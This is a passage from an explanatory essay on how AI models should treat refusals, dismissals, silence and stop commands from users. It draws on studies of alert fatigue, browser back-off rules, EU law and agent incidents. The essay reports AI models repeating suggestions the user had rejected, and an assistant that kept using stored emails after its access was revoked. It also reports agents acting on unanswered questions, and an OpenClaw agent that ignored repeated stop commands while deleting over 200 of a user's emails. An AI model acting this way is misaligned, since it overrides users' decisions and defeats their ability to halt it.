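A simpler test had not revealed this problem. When Chen and colleagues showed the models a mostly random list of failed changes, the models chose one of them in only 5 of 180 cases. The results probably differed because the failed changes in the longer experiment were the models' own earlier choices. The models had picked those changes because they looked promising, and still favoured them when the researchers removed the whole history.

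The wording of the record strongly affected how often the models repeated a failed change. In a sample of 120 situations from the experiment, they did so 30% of the time. This fell to 9% when the researchers added a sentence stating that the listed changes were already in use or had been "tried with it and rejected". Listing the same changes without explaining why they were listed made little difference. Adding "Do not propose any of them" lowered the rate to 3%, although this further drop could have been due to chance.

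The rejections in this experiment came from an automatic test, so the results may not carry over to refusals from people. The models were also fairly small. In a separate comparison, a model that reasoned at length before answering repeated a failed change in 2 of 40 situations, while a related model that answered directly did so in 18.

But Ruth's assistant is in a similar position. It suggested Friday because that looked like the best day, and it still does after she refuses. A developer who tests the assistant with random refusals may therefore miss the ones it is most likely to break, which are refusals of the suggestions it ranks highest. The assistant should also be given a plain statement that Ruth has refused to move the meeting, so that it doesn't have to find her "No thanks" among dozens of messages. Some repeats still occurred in the experiment even with such a statement, so a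 hard setting should also block the offer wherever code can recognise it.

### What else has to stop

An assistant that has stopped sending messages may still be reading Ruth's calendar and email. Even if she cuts off its access, it may have kept copies.

Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, tested a personal assistant called Instinct in August 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026), she disconnected it from her Google account, and three hours later it sent her a summary of her emails. The connection was off, but Instinct had kept copies of earlier messages to search later.

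The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, claims that Instinct kept accessing inboxes after users revoked its access. The AI Incident Database found no confirmation of this, and reports that the last stored email dated from before Vo disconnected the account.

Deleting the copies was a separate problem. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports that another tester, Peter Yang, couldn't get Instinct to delete his Gmail records until the company added a deletion tool after public complaints.

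Vo had turned off the flow of new emails, and Instinct obeyed literally, but few people who disconnect their email would expect a summary of it that afternoon. When a person cuts off access, the assistant should also stop using what it has already collected, unless the person asks it to continue. Deleting that data can't be undone, so the assistant should leave the choice to the person and offer it on the same screen as the off switch.

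The narrower the refusal, the less the assistant has to stop doing. If Ruth says "No thanks" to one offer, the assistant can go on reading her calendar. If she refuses all suggestions about meetings, it no longer has a reason to search her calendar for clashes, though it can still open the calendar when she asks what she is doing on Thursday. If she says "Stop watching" or "Go away", it should stop all background reading that serves only to produce offers.

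A refusal has to remain in force even after the user deletes the assistant's memories. If Ruth deletes everything the assistant remembers about her, including the note that she wants no suggestions, the assistant may start making them again the next morning. The assistant should therefore store her refusals as settings, separately from its memories of her.

### Emergencies

Suppose Ruth has told her assistant, "Stop messaging me." That night, a sensor in her kitchen alerts the assistant to a gas leak. A week later, the assistant notices that she hasn't filed her tax return, which is due at midnight, and that she will be fined £100 if she files late.

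Under a strict rule, the assistant stays silent both times. Ruth loses £100, which she might accept in exchange for being left alone. But the leak could kill her and her neighbours, and she almost certainly wasn't thinking of gas leaks when she told the assistant to stop. A strict rule is acceptable only if something else will warn her, such as a siren on the sensor that the assistant can't silence.

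Ruth could instead fix a short list of exceptions in advance, perhaps gas, smoke and calls from her son's school. The assistant would then warn her about the leak but not mention the tax return. She would know what could interrupt her, and code outside the model could enforce most of the list. But a list can't cover everything. If she didn't think to include floods, the assistant wouldn't wake her even if a river near her house was about to flood.

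The assistant could also use its own judgement. It would surely report the leak, and would probably report the flood and the tax deadline too. But real emergencies are rare, so even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. An assistant that considers 20 possible messages a day and wrongly treats 1% of them as emergencies would break her refusal about 73 times a year. If she has one real emergency every five years, she would get about 365 false alarms for each useful warning, and might well have stopped reading the messages before the useful one arrived. Telling the assistant to be careful may not help much, since a similar instruction made little difference in INT-Bench.

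The short list is the best of these policies, with two additions. The list should come with the main dangers to life already on it, where Ruth can see them, because few people will write a good list themselves. The assistant should also be allowed to report an immediate danger to someone's life that isn't on the list. That covers the flood but not the fine, and leaves much less room for judgement than "anything important".

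American phone law has comparable exceptions. Robocalls made for an emergency purpose don't need consent. The FCC also lets banks send fraud alerts without consent, but they can send no more than three messages about each event over three days and must stop immediately if the customer opts out.

An assistant's warning should be just as limited. "The sensor in your kitchen reports a gas leak" is enough, and the assistant shouldn't also mention the budget meeting. If she doesn't respond, it may need to repeat the warning or ring her, because she could be asleep. If she replies that the sensor is faulty, the assistant should stop passing on that sensor's alerts until she has had it repaired. Her original refusal still applies to everything else.

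The tax return is easier to deal with when Ruth first refuses. If she had already asked for a reminder on the day it was due, "Stop messaging me" would cancel that too, perhaps without her realising. The assistant can tell her in the message confirming her refusal: "I've stopped all messages, including your tax reminder on the 31st."

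## What repeated dismissal means

A dismissal is harder to interpret than an explicit refusal, because a busy user may swipe away even a useful offer. Several dismissals make it more likely that the user doesn't want such offers at all, but how much more likely depends on when the user dismissed them.

### Counting dismissals

Suppose the assistant begins with even odds that Ruth doesn't want its offers to move meetings. If she doesn't want them, she dismisses each one with probability 0.9. If she does want them, she still dismisses each one with probability 0.4, because some come at bad moments. After one dismissal, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she doesn't want the offers:

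0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.69

After one dismissal, there is still a 31% chance that she would welcome an offer at a better time. The probability that she doesn't want offers rises to 84% after a second dismissal and 92% after a third, because each dismissal multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25.

This calculation treats each offer as a separate test, which is reasonable if the three arrive on different days. But if all three arrive during one meeting and Ruth dismisses the first because she is busy, she will still be busy when the others arrive and will almost certainly dismiss them too. Suppose that after the first dismissal, she dismisses each later offer in that meeting with probability 0.9 if she wants such offers and 0.98 if she doesn't. Each extra dismissal then multiplies the odds that she doesn't want them by only about 1.09. After all three, the probability that she doesn't want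 the offers is 0.73, hardly more than after one. The assistant should therefore count the separate occasions on which she dismissed offers, not the individual dismissals.

How strongly a dismissal counts as evidence also depends on Ruth's habits. If she clears nearly every notification on her phone, she might dismiss 85% of the offers she wants and 90% of those she doesn't. Three dismissals on three different days would then raise the probability that she doesn't want the offers from 0.5 to only 0.54.

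Dismissing offers about several different meetings is better evidence that a user doesn't want that kind of offer at all than dismissing the same offer repeatedly. The same is true of explicit refusals.

### Developers who had just said no

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, recorded how developers responded to unprompted offers from an assistant called ProAIDE. Fifteen professional developers used it in Fleet, JetBrains' code editor, for five working days in May and June 2025 on their existing projects. Two of the four authors worked at JetBrains.

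ProAIDE offered to improve the quality of their code at three points:

- after a developer gave the editor's AI an unclear instruction
- after a developer declined an edit that the AI had proposed
- after a commit, when a developer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history

ProAIDE made 229 offers. Each began as a small notice, which the developer could open, dismiss or ignore. Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit. Of the 35 that followed an unclear instruction, they opened 46%, dismissed 23% and ignored the rest. Of the 39 that followed a declined edit, they opened only 31% and dismissed 62%.

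ProAIDE made those follow-ups because its designers guessed that someone who turned down an edit might still want help, perhaps an explanation or a different solution. Ruth's assistant makes the same guess if it suggests Monday after she has turned down Friday. One participant said the follow-ups felt "like advertisement". The guess was right for another participant, who would have liked ProAIDE to take the failed request straight to the chat window without asking, although the same person found it annoying to have to close its notices.

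Before the main study, Kuo and colleagues watched seven JetBrains developers try an early version in sessions of about an hour. They found that developers often rejected a suggestion because they were switching to another task, not because they disapproved of it. This supports assuming a fairly high probability, such as the 0.4 in Ruth's case, that people will dismiss an offer they want.

The difference between 31% and 52% can't all be attributed to timing. After a commit, ProAIDE showed a notice in a corner of the screen offering to review finished work, while its other notices appeared near the cursor and offered different help. There were also only 39 follow-ups to declined edits.

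The number of machines in use fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth, though eight participants chose to keep using ProAIDE after the required five days. Because response rates stayed steady throughout, Kuo and colleagues conclude that developers disliked the follow-ups to declined edits for a deeper reason than unfamiliarity. But steady rates are hard to interpret when more than half the machines have dropped out. If the most annoyed developers stopped first, the overall dismissal rate could stay level even while individual developers were losing patience. The usage records were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match dismissals to survey answers. They could report which moments led to dismissals, but not how a person's third dismissal differed from their first.

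### Doctors who override warnings

Medical software provides much better evidence on repetition. It may warn doctors when they prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to, or remind them, when they open a patient's record, that a vaccination is due. Doctors usually override these alerts. People often blame "alert fatigue", which can mean either that doctors are overloaded by too many alerts at once or that they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times.

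Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The records contained nearly 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

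The results pointed to overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that were repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of them, the flu vaccination reminder, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

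After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% after accepting it the first time. A first override was therefore a strong sign that they would override the reminder again, but they still accepted about one repeat in eight. That acceptance rate might justify repeating a reminder about a cancer test, but it would hardly justify repeating an offer to move a budget meeting.

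The study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But its findings suggest that Ruth may be dismissing offers because she gets too many. If her assistant sends ten in a morning and she swipes them all away, she may still have been willing to consider two or three. The assistant should try sending fewer before it concludes that she wants none.

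Ancker and colleagues didn't check whether the clinicians were right to override the alerts, but the 23 studies that Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* did. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

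How often people override an alert doesn't show whether they were right to. In one set of outpatient records in the review, prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidneys. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A rule that silenced frequently overridden alerts would silence both kinds. All five of the studies that looked at harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs.

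Prescribers may override a correct warning because it comes while they are doing something else. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and seeing an alert about the patient's resuscitation status. The alert was about something important, but the clinician had a good reason to close it because updating the status was not a priority just then.

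Some researchers have built software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and hides the ones they tend to override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, reports that such software has proved feasible in single-site studies. Hiding the allergy alerts that doctors rightly override could make prescribing safer, but hiding the kidney alerts as well could make it more dangerous. A developer who trains an assistant to avoid dismissals runs a similar risk.

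Ruth's assistant can partly avoid the problem by separating its offers from the facts behind them. If she keeps dismissing its offers to move the budget meeting, it can stop making them and still mark the clash with her dentist appointment on her calendar, where she will see it when she looks.

### Back-off rules in browsers and phones

A back-off rule makes offers less frequent, or stops them, after a set number of refusals or dismissals. Web browsers and phones have used such rules for years to limit permission requests.

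Chrome shows a prompt when a website requests someone's location or permission to send them notifications. The person can allow the request, block it or close the prompt without deciding. Originally, allowing or blocking was always a lasting decision, but a site could ask again after someone closed the prompt. Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome* reports that the company's research found people are often not ready to make a lasting decision, because they first want to see what they would get in return. Chrome has since added "Allow this time" for location, camera and microphone.

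*Intent to Implement And Ship* (Ng, 2017), by a Chrome engineer, proposed limiting how often a site could ask for a permission, and Chrome introduced the rule that summer. After someone dismisses a prompt three times, the site can't show it for a week. If they dismiss it again after that, the site has to wait another week. Chrome counts dismissals separately for each site and each permission, so someone who dismisses three requests for their location can still get a request to use their camera.

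Ng based the number three on data from Chrome users. Of the prompts that people allowed or blocked, over 95% had fewer than three earlier dismissals. Of the prompts that people dismissed, over 25% had three or more. These figures imply that once people had dismissed a prompt three times, the odds that they would allow or block it next time, rather than dismiss it again, were less than a sixth of what they had been. The odds that they would allow it were even lower, because some people chose to block.

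Chromium, the open-source code on which Chrome is built, has a *permission decision auto blocker* that counts closed prompts separately from ignored ones. The blocker's limit also depends on whether the prompt was a normal one or a less noticeable "quiet" one. An assistant could likewise count a dismissal differently depending on whether its offer made Ruth's phone buzz or just appeared in a list.

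Chrome uses growing delays for another kind of prompt, which offers to sign people in to a website with an account they have elsewhere. According to Google's *FedCM API customization and opt-out*, closing the prompt once hides it on that site for two hours. Closing it a second time in a row hides it for a day, a third time for a week, and every time after that for four weeks.

On Android, if someone taps "Deny" more than once for the same permission, the app can't show them that request again for as long as it stays installed, according to Google's *Request runtime permissions*. Google treats the second denial as meaning "don't ask again".

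These rules allow very different amounts of asking. The last column of this table assumes that the person always turns the request down and that the website or app asks again as soon as it can:

| Rule | What happens | Most requests in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's permission prompts, as introduced in 2017 | A one-week stop after the third dismissal and each later one | 55 |
| Chrome's sign-in prompts | Stops of two hours, a day, a week, then four weeks each time | 16 |
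| Android's permission requests | A permanent stop after the second "Deny" | 2 |

A fixed count is simple, but it treats three dismissals in five minutes the same as three in a month. Waiting longer after each dismissal before repeating the offer reduces this problem. If Ruth dismisses an offer during a meeting, a two-hour pause will usually outlast the meeting, so a second dismissal will be better evidence that she doesn't want the offer. Longer pauses also mean fewer interruptions while the assistant is still learning whether she wants it.

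A permanent stop protects people best, but two dismissals would be weak grounds for one. In Ruth's example, there is still about a one in six chance after two dismissals that she wants the offers. Android's rule is easier to defend because "Deny" is an explicit refusal. If a refusal is read as a command, the rule is too lenient, since an app can ask again after the first "Deny". Google advises developers to ask only when someone starts to use a feature that needs the permission, but an app that ignores this advice can still ask a second time.

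The rules in the table also have the advantage that the browser or phone counts the refusals, and a website or app can't change the count to get another try. But a company that makes an assistant usually writes both the offers and the rule that limits them, so it can loosen the rule when it wants more people to accept.

### How an offer can return

It is fairest to let the person bring back an offer they have stopped. Chrome keeps a list of sites that can't show sign-in prompts, and Google explains that people can allow the prompts again by removing a site from the list or using the icon beside the address bar. Ruth could likewise restore an offer by removing it from her assistant's list of stopped offers.

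She might also do something that makes the offer relevant. If someone has denied an app access to their microphone and then taps its "record" button, the app has to explain why nothing happens. Google tells developers to make clear which features don't work without the permission, but warns that "persistent nagging to reconsider is not respectful of their choice". It also tells them not to link to the phone's settings to try to change the person's mind. Similarly, if Ruth asks why her Thursday looks so crowded, the assistant can mention that the budget meeting could move.

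An acceptance is good evidence that earlier dismissals were about timing. Google's own sign-in prompt, One Tap, uses the same growing delays in browsers that don't manage them themselves. According to Google's *Understand the One Tap user experience*, the delays reset once the person signs in with One Tap or Google's sign-in button. Suppose Ruth accepts 30% of the offers she wants but only 2% of those she doesn't want, either by mistake or to make them go away. If she accepts one after three dismissals on different days, the probability that she doesn't want such offers falls from 0.92 to 0.43. That is slightly below the assistant's starting estimate of 0.5, so resetting the count is reasonable.

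For offers to move her meetings, a sensible rule might be for the assistant to make no more that day after the first dismissal and to wait a week after the second. After the third, it would stop sending them and only add them to her list of held-back offers. At that point there is about an 8% chance that she wants the next one, so under Horvitz's rule another message would be worthwhile only if a wanted offer helped her more than 11 times as much as an unwanted one harmed her.

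Each offer should also include a small button that lets Ruth explicitly refuse all offers of that kind, so that she doesn't have to dismiss three of them to make them stop.

### Nagging

Designers call it "nagging" when software keeps asking for something a person has already turned down. In *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, Vargas (2026) complains that apps keep inviting people to use AI no matter how often they dismiss the invitations.

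Nagging can work even on people who never change their minds. Someone who doesn't want an offer might still have a 2% chance of accepting it each time they are asked, by mistake or out of weariness. The chance that they accept at least once is then about 4% with two requests, 28% with 16, and 67% with 55. A company that measured only how many people eventually accepted would conclude that asking more often works very well.

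Article 25 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) bars online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate people or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. One such practice, according to Recital 67 in the Act's explanatory introduction, is repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made.

The DSA Observatory's *Investigation* reports that after someone turns off Snapchat's notifications, the app shows a pop-up every few days asking them to allow notifications. It argues that Article 25 specifically prohibits this, but the Act is less direct. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* mentions repeated requests, "especially" through pop-ups, in a list of practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines. The prohibition itself is general, so a regulator would still have to show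 that Snapchat's pop-ups manipulate people or seriously impair their choices.

Article 25 also covers only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which spread their users' content to the public. It might apply to an assistant's offers inside a social network, but probably not to an assistant that only texts its own user. It excludes practices already covered by the EU's data protection law or its directive on unfair commercial practices, so that directive may apply instead when a company nags its customers to buy something.

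The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, may soon replace the directive by turning its rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would also add nearly twenty new obligations, but the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of its ideas, including a ban on manipulative interfaces, but think its protection of people who deal with AI agents still needs close study.

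Article 25's wording on repeated requests also raises a problem for dismissals, because it concerns choices that people have "already" made. Turning notifications off is clearly a choice, but someone who closes a pop-up may only have put off choosing, which is how Chrome treats it. If regulators took the same view, a company could keep asking by giving people no way to refuse except to close the message.

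## What silence means

Silence is even harder to interpret than a dismissal, because it doesn't show that the user saw the message. If the assistant offers on Tuesday morning to move Ruth's budget meeting and she hasn't replied by lunchtime, she may not have seen the offer, or she may be busy, undecided, politely declining or content for the assistant to go ahead.

### How much silence reveals

Suppose Ruth leaves 80% of unwanted offers unanswered, and 60% of wanted ones. If the assistant starts with even odds, her silence raises the probability that she doesn't want the offer to

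0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57

A dismissal raised it to 0.69 in the earlier example. Ruth would have to ignore offers on three separate days to provide about as much evidence as one dismissal.

Many messaging systems report whether a message reached the phone and whether someone opened it. Suppose Ruth never sees 40% of the offers. To produce the same overall figures, she must leave two-thirds of the unwanted offers she sees unanswered, and one-third of the wanted ones. If the assistant knows she opened the message, her silence raises the probability that she doesn't want the offer to 0.67, almost as much as a dismissal would. If it knows the message never arrived, the probability stays at 0.5, and the assistant can resend the offer without pestering her.

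Read receipts can mislead. Ruth might read the whole message in a preview on her locked screen without triggering a receipt, or open it by accident without reading it. Receipts also can't show whether someone who has read a message is busy, undecided, declining or satisfied.

To find that out, the assistant would have to watch her more closely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded people's facial reactions to a computer agent doing a task badly. They trained a neural network to infer from these reactions which events in the task were better or worse, and the agent then used live viewers' reactions to improve. They write that an agent could learn this way "at no cost to the human". That is true of effort, since nobody has to press a button, but the method needs a camera pointed at the person's face.

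Facial expressions are also an inconsistent guide to what a silent user thinks. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), some people smiled or nodded when a robot acted correctly and frowned or looked away when it didn't. But they differed noticeably in how expressive they were, and some reactions didn't fit what the robot had done.

A camera would also film whoever was sitting near Ruth, and it would take away her freedom not to answer, because the assistant would look for an answer in her face. She would get little in return, because the assistant should leave the meeting alone and not press her whether she is busy, undecided or politely declining. A failed delivery would give the assistant a reason to resend the message, but it can detect that without watching her.

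### Learning one person's habit

People also mean different things by silence. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran towards one edge. The trainer could then reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

In Loftin and colleagues' model, the trainer first judges whether the dog acted correctly, and gets this wrong with probability ε. After an action they consider correct, they stay silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise give a reward. After one they consider incorrect, they stay silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punish the dog. The probability of silence is therefore:

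- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct action
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after an incorrect action

Suppose a trainer rewards most correct actions but rarely punishes incorrect ones, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. This trainer stays silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones. If the dog was equally likely to be correct or incorrect, silence means an 86% chance that it was incorrect. For a trainer who mostly punishes, with the two μ values swapped, silence means an 86% chance that the dog was correct. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information.

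A learner can work out whether its trainer's silence tends to mean approval or disapproval. It can first learn the correct action in some situations from explicit rewards and punishments. It can then check whether the trainer tends to stay silent after correct or incorrect actions in those situations, and use the answer to interpret silence elsewhere.

In the first two studies, trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes in 125 of 227 sessions. They usually responded to both correct and incorrect actions in 93 sessions, and mostly punished mistakes and let correct actions pass in silence in only 6. Loftin and colleagues had deliberately recruited some people with dog-training experience, who often learn to reward and not punish. Among paid online workers, responding to both kinds of action was much more common, but using silence as approval was still rare.

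In the second study, a learner that inferred the trainer's habit learned the right response to all 12 positions in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a learner that ignored silence. Only 26 people completed any training, and most had some experience with dogs, so the advantage would probably be smaller among people who respond to nearly everything.

When a simulated trainer mostly punished mistakes, a learner that inferred this needed 76 steps on average to identify the task, compared with 191 for a learner that ignored silence. A learner that wrongly assumed silence meant disapproval failed to learn the task in most runs.

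Some methods for training chatbots nevertheless apply one rule to everyone. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) uses whether a person replied as one sign of how good the chatbot's last message was. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a language model to classify people's replies as positive or negative feedback. The prompt has the model count moving on to the next stage as positive, but lean towards negative when a reply sounds neutral. The first method would give the wrong result for a person who goes quiet when satisfied, and the second for a person who moves on after giving up.

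Ruth's assistant could learn her habit from what she does after leaving an offer unanswered. If she often makes the suggested change herself an hour later, her silence is poor evidence that the suggestion was bad, though she may still prefer to make such changes without help. Silence is harder for the assistant to interpret than it was for the virtual dog, whose trainers watched every action, because Ruth may not have seen the offer.

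Habits can also change. About 15% of sessions in the first study began with one pattern of feedback and ended with another. One trainer rewarded every success at first, then began punishing mistakes once the dog had "learned" the task. The assistant should give more weight to Ruth's recent behaviour.

### Offers and requests for permission

Silence is weak evidence, so if Ruth doesn't answer an offer, the assistant should wait before contacting her again, but it need not give up. If the dentist charges for cancellations after noon on Wednesday, one reminder that morning is reasonable.

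When Ruth doesn't answer a request for permission, a better estimate of what she wants doesn't settle whether the assistant may act. Permission is something she gives, as philosophers of consent argue. Even with good evidence that she was one of the rare people who mean approval by silence, the assistant would only be predicting that she would say yes. The message about the budget meeting is both an offer and a request, so the assistant may remind her about it but may not write to her colleagues.

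Ruth can give her silence a meaning. If she says, "Go ahead unless I tell you otherwise by noon," she has already given conditional permission. The assistant can't create the same arrangement by writing, "I'll move the meeting at noon unless you object," because she may not see the message until one o'clock.

European data protection law has a similar rule. Recital 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU's Court of Justice quotes in *Orange Romania*, requires "a clear affirmative act" before someone counts as having agreed to the use of their personal data, and states that "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent." A recital explains a law and is not binding by itself, but the court has relied on this one. Mondaq's *Pre-Checked Boxes Do Not Constitute Valid Consent Under GDPR* describes the case of Planet49, a company whose online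 lottery used a pre-ticked box for accepting cookies. The court reasoned that people must give consent actively.

The recital concerns personal data, so it is relevant when an assistant asks for Ruth's consent to read her email, but not every time it asks to move a meeting. Its reasoning applies to both, though, because someone who leaves a pre-ticked box alone may have agreed or may not have noticed it, and the same is true of someone who doesn't answer a message.

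The assistant also can't solve this by repeating the question until she answers. Under the recital, electronic requests for consent must not be "unnecessarily disruptive", according to the longer extract on deceptive.design, a website about manipulative interfaces.

### Agents that stop waiting

Some agents continue when a question goes unanswered for too long. This is most common in programming, where an agent may need a decision mid-task while the developer is at lunch.

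In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer describes thinking over a question from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. When the developer looked back, the agent had picked an answer and started work. It did this twice more before the developer discovered that it waited only 60 seconds. According to Anthropic's July 2026 release notes, the agent no longer continues without an answer by default.

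Users can still turn the timer on and set it to 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes (Tsukuboshi, 2026, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*). If nobody interacts with the question in that time, the agent takes whichever option is already selected. This works much like a pre-ticked box, except that the user chose to turn the timer on.

Jules, Google's programming agent, shows the user a plan before it writes any code. If the user leaves the page, a timer eventually approves the plan, "so there is no need to babysit", according to *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. In *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026), Google reports that having a second agent check these plans reduced the rate of failed tasks by 9.5%. The second agent may find a flaw in the plan, but it can't give the user's permission or detect a preference the user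 never mentioned.

The stakes are fairly low because Jules works on a copy of the code in a virtual machine, and developers can review its changes before merging them (InfoQ, 2025). If the plan was wrong, they can discard the work.

OpenClaw treats an unanswered question differently from an unanswered request for permission. According to OpenClaw's *Ask user*, an ordinary question expires after 15 minutes by default, and the agent then uses its best judgment. Work that needs the user to do something only a person can do, such as sign in to a website, stays blocked. According to another page of OpenClaw's documentation, if nobody decides in time on a request to run a command on the user's computer, the software treats the request as denied.

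An agent should treat silence as a denial by default, and it should then respect that denial. In an earlier version of its instructions for developers, Anthropic warned that if a request went unanswered for 60 seconds, Claude would assume a denial "and try a different approach". Trying a different approach is harmless if it needs no permission. But if Ruth hasn't answered a request to email her colleagues, the assistant shouldn't message them on Slack instead. Under Anthropic's current instructions, a request can stay open indefinitely while the agent pauses.

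An agent also needs to be able to tell a timeout from a deliberate skip. Agents from Pimcore, a company that makes data management software, wait five minutes by default and then receive the message "No response from user (timed out)", according to Pimcore's *Interactive Input*. In *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the agent received the same message when a question timed out as when a user deliberately skipped it. In one case, the user had typed an answer but not yet submitted it. In *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*, Cursor's staff later described a fix that keeps the question open until the user responds.

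### When an agent may continue

The best argument for continuing is that waiting can waste a lot of time over a trivial choice. Tsukuboshi describes returning to a long task to find that the agent had stopped to ask a question. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to draft a budget report while she is out, and it doesn't know whether she would prefer a chart or a table. It has a 70% chance of guessing correctly, which would save her an hour. If it guesses wrong, she needs ten minutes to fix the draft. On average, continuing saves her 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 10 = 39 minutes.

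But a choice that is easy to reverse can become hard to reverse once other work depends on it. If the assistant builds the whole report around the chart, and replacing it would take three hours, continuing loses her 12 minutes on average. A person who has been quiet for 60 seconds may also just be thinking. Short timers force people to keep watching the agent in case it asks something, which defeats the purpose of delegating.

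Mercer (2026) suggests in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a blog post from a company that sells tools for agents, that an agent can choose for itself when it is only reading but should stop before it changes files, sends messages, or buys or deletes anything. The rule is safe but stricter than necessary, since it would stop the agent from writing a draft to a file, and Ruth can easily discard a draft.

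Under a better rule, the assistant may continue without an answer if the step is part of a task Ruth has already given it and she can easily undo the step before it affects anyone else. Otherwise, it should leave the question open and do any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

Under this rule, the assistant may choose the chart but may not send the report to her team or move the budget meeting. She could move the meeting back on the calendar, but by the time she sees the change, four people may have rearranged their Fridays.

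When the assistant does continue, it should note in the draft that it chose the chart because she hadn't answered, so she knows to check that decision. The timer should stop as soon as she starts typing a reply.

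## Stopping a task already under way

An assistant that keeps working while Ruth is away may be halfway through a task when she tells it to stop. Suppose she has approved the move to Friday, and the assistant has changed the calendar and written to two of her four colleagues. Her manager then asks her to keep Thursday, so she texts the assistant "Stop."

Ruth's message has to reach the program doing the work, which may be busy sending the third email. The assistant may also have given part of the job, such as finding a free room, to a sub-agent, a second agent that works for the first and may never see her messages. Even an immediate stop leaves two people expecting the meeting on Friday and two expecting it on Thursday, which is worse than if all four expected the same day. These problems don't arise in the off-switch game, where switching off is instant and worth exactly 0.

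### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to".

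Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post about what happened next and describes her screenshot. At 6.00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it, "like I was defusing a bomb". International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she later told the agent it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

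Yue believes that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that the resulting summary left out her instruction. This is plausible, but Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents it only as her belief. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This answer seems to contradict her explanation, but it is weak evidence about what the model could read during the deletions, because a language model can write that sort of apology using only the information in the question.

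Compaction might explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued, because Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were new. Two later changes to OpenClaw suggest possible reasons, though neither is confirmed.

One issue is which words count as a command to stop. OpenClaw (2026) reports that test version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that halt an agent. The earlier version therefore probably treated two of Yue's messages as ordinary conversation. Another issue is when an agent reads ordinary messages. The OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) reports that a version released about two months later began passing new messages to a working agent by default. In February, Yue's messages may have been held until the agent finished.

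### Receiving the message

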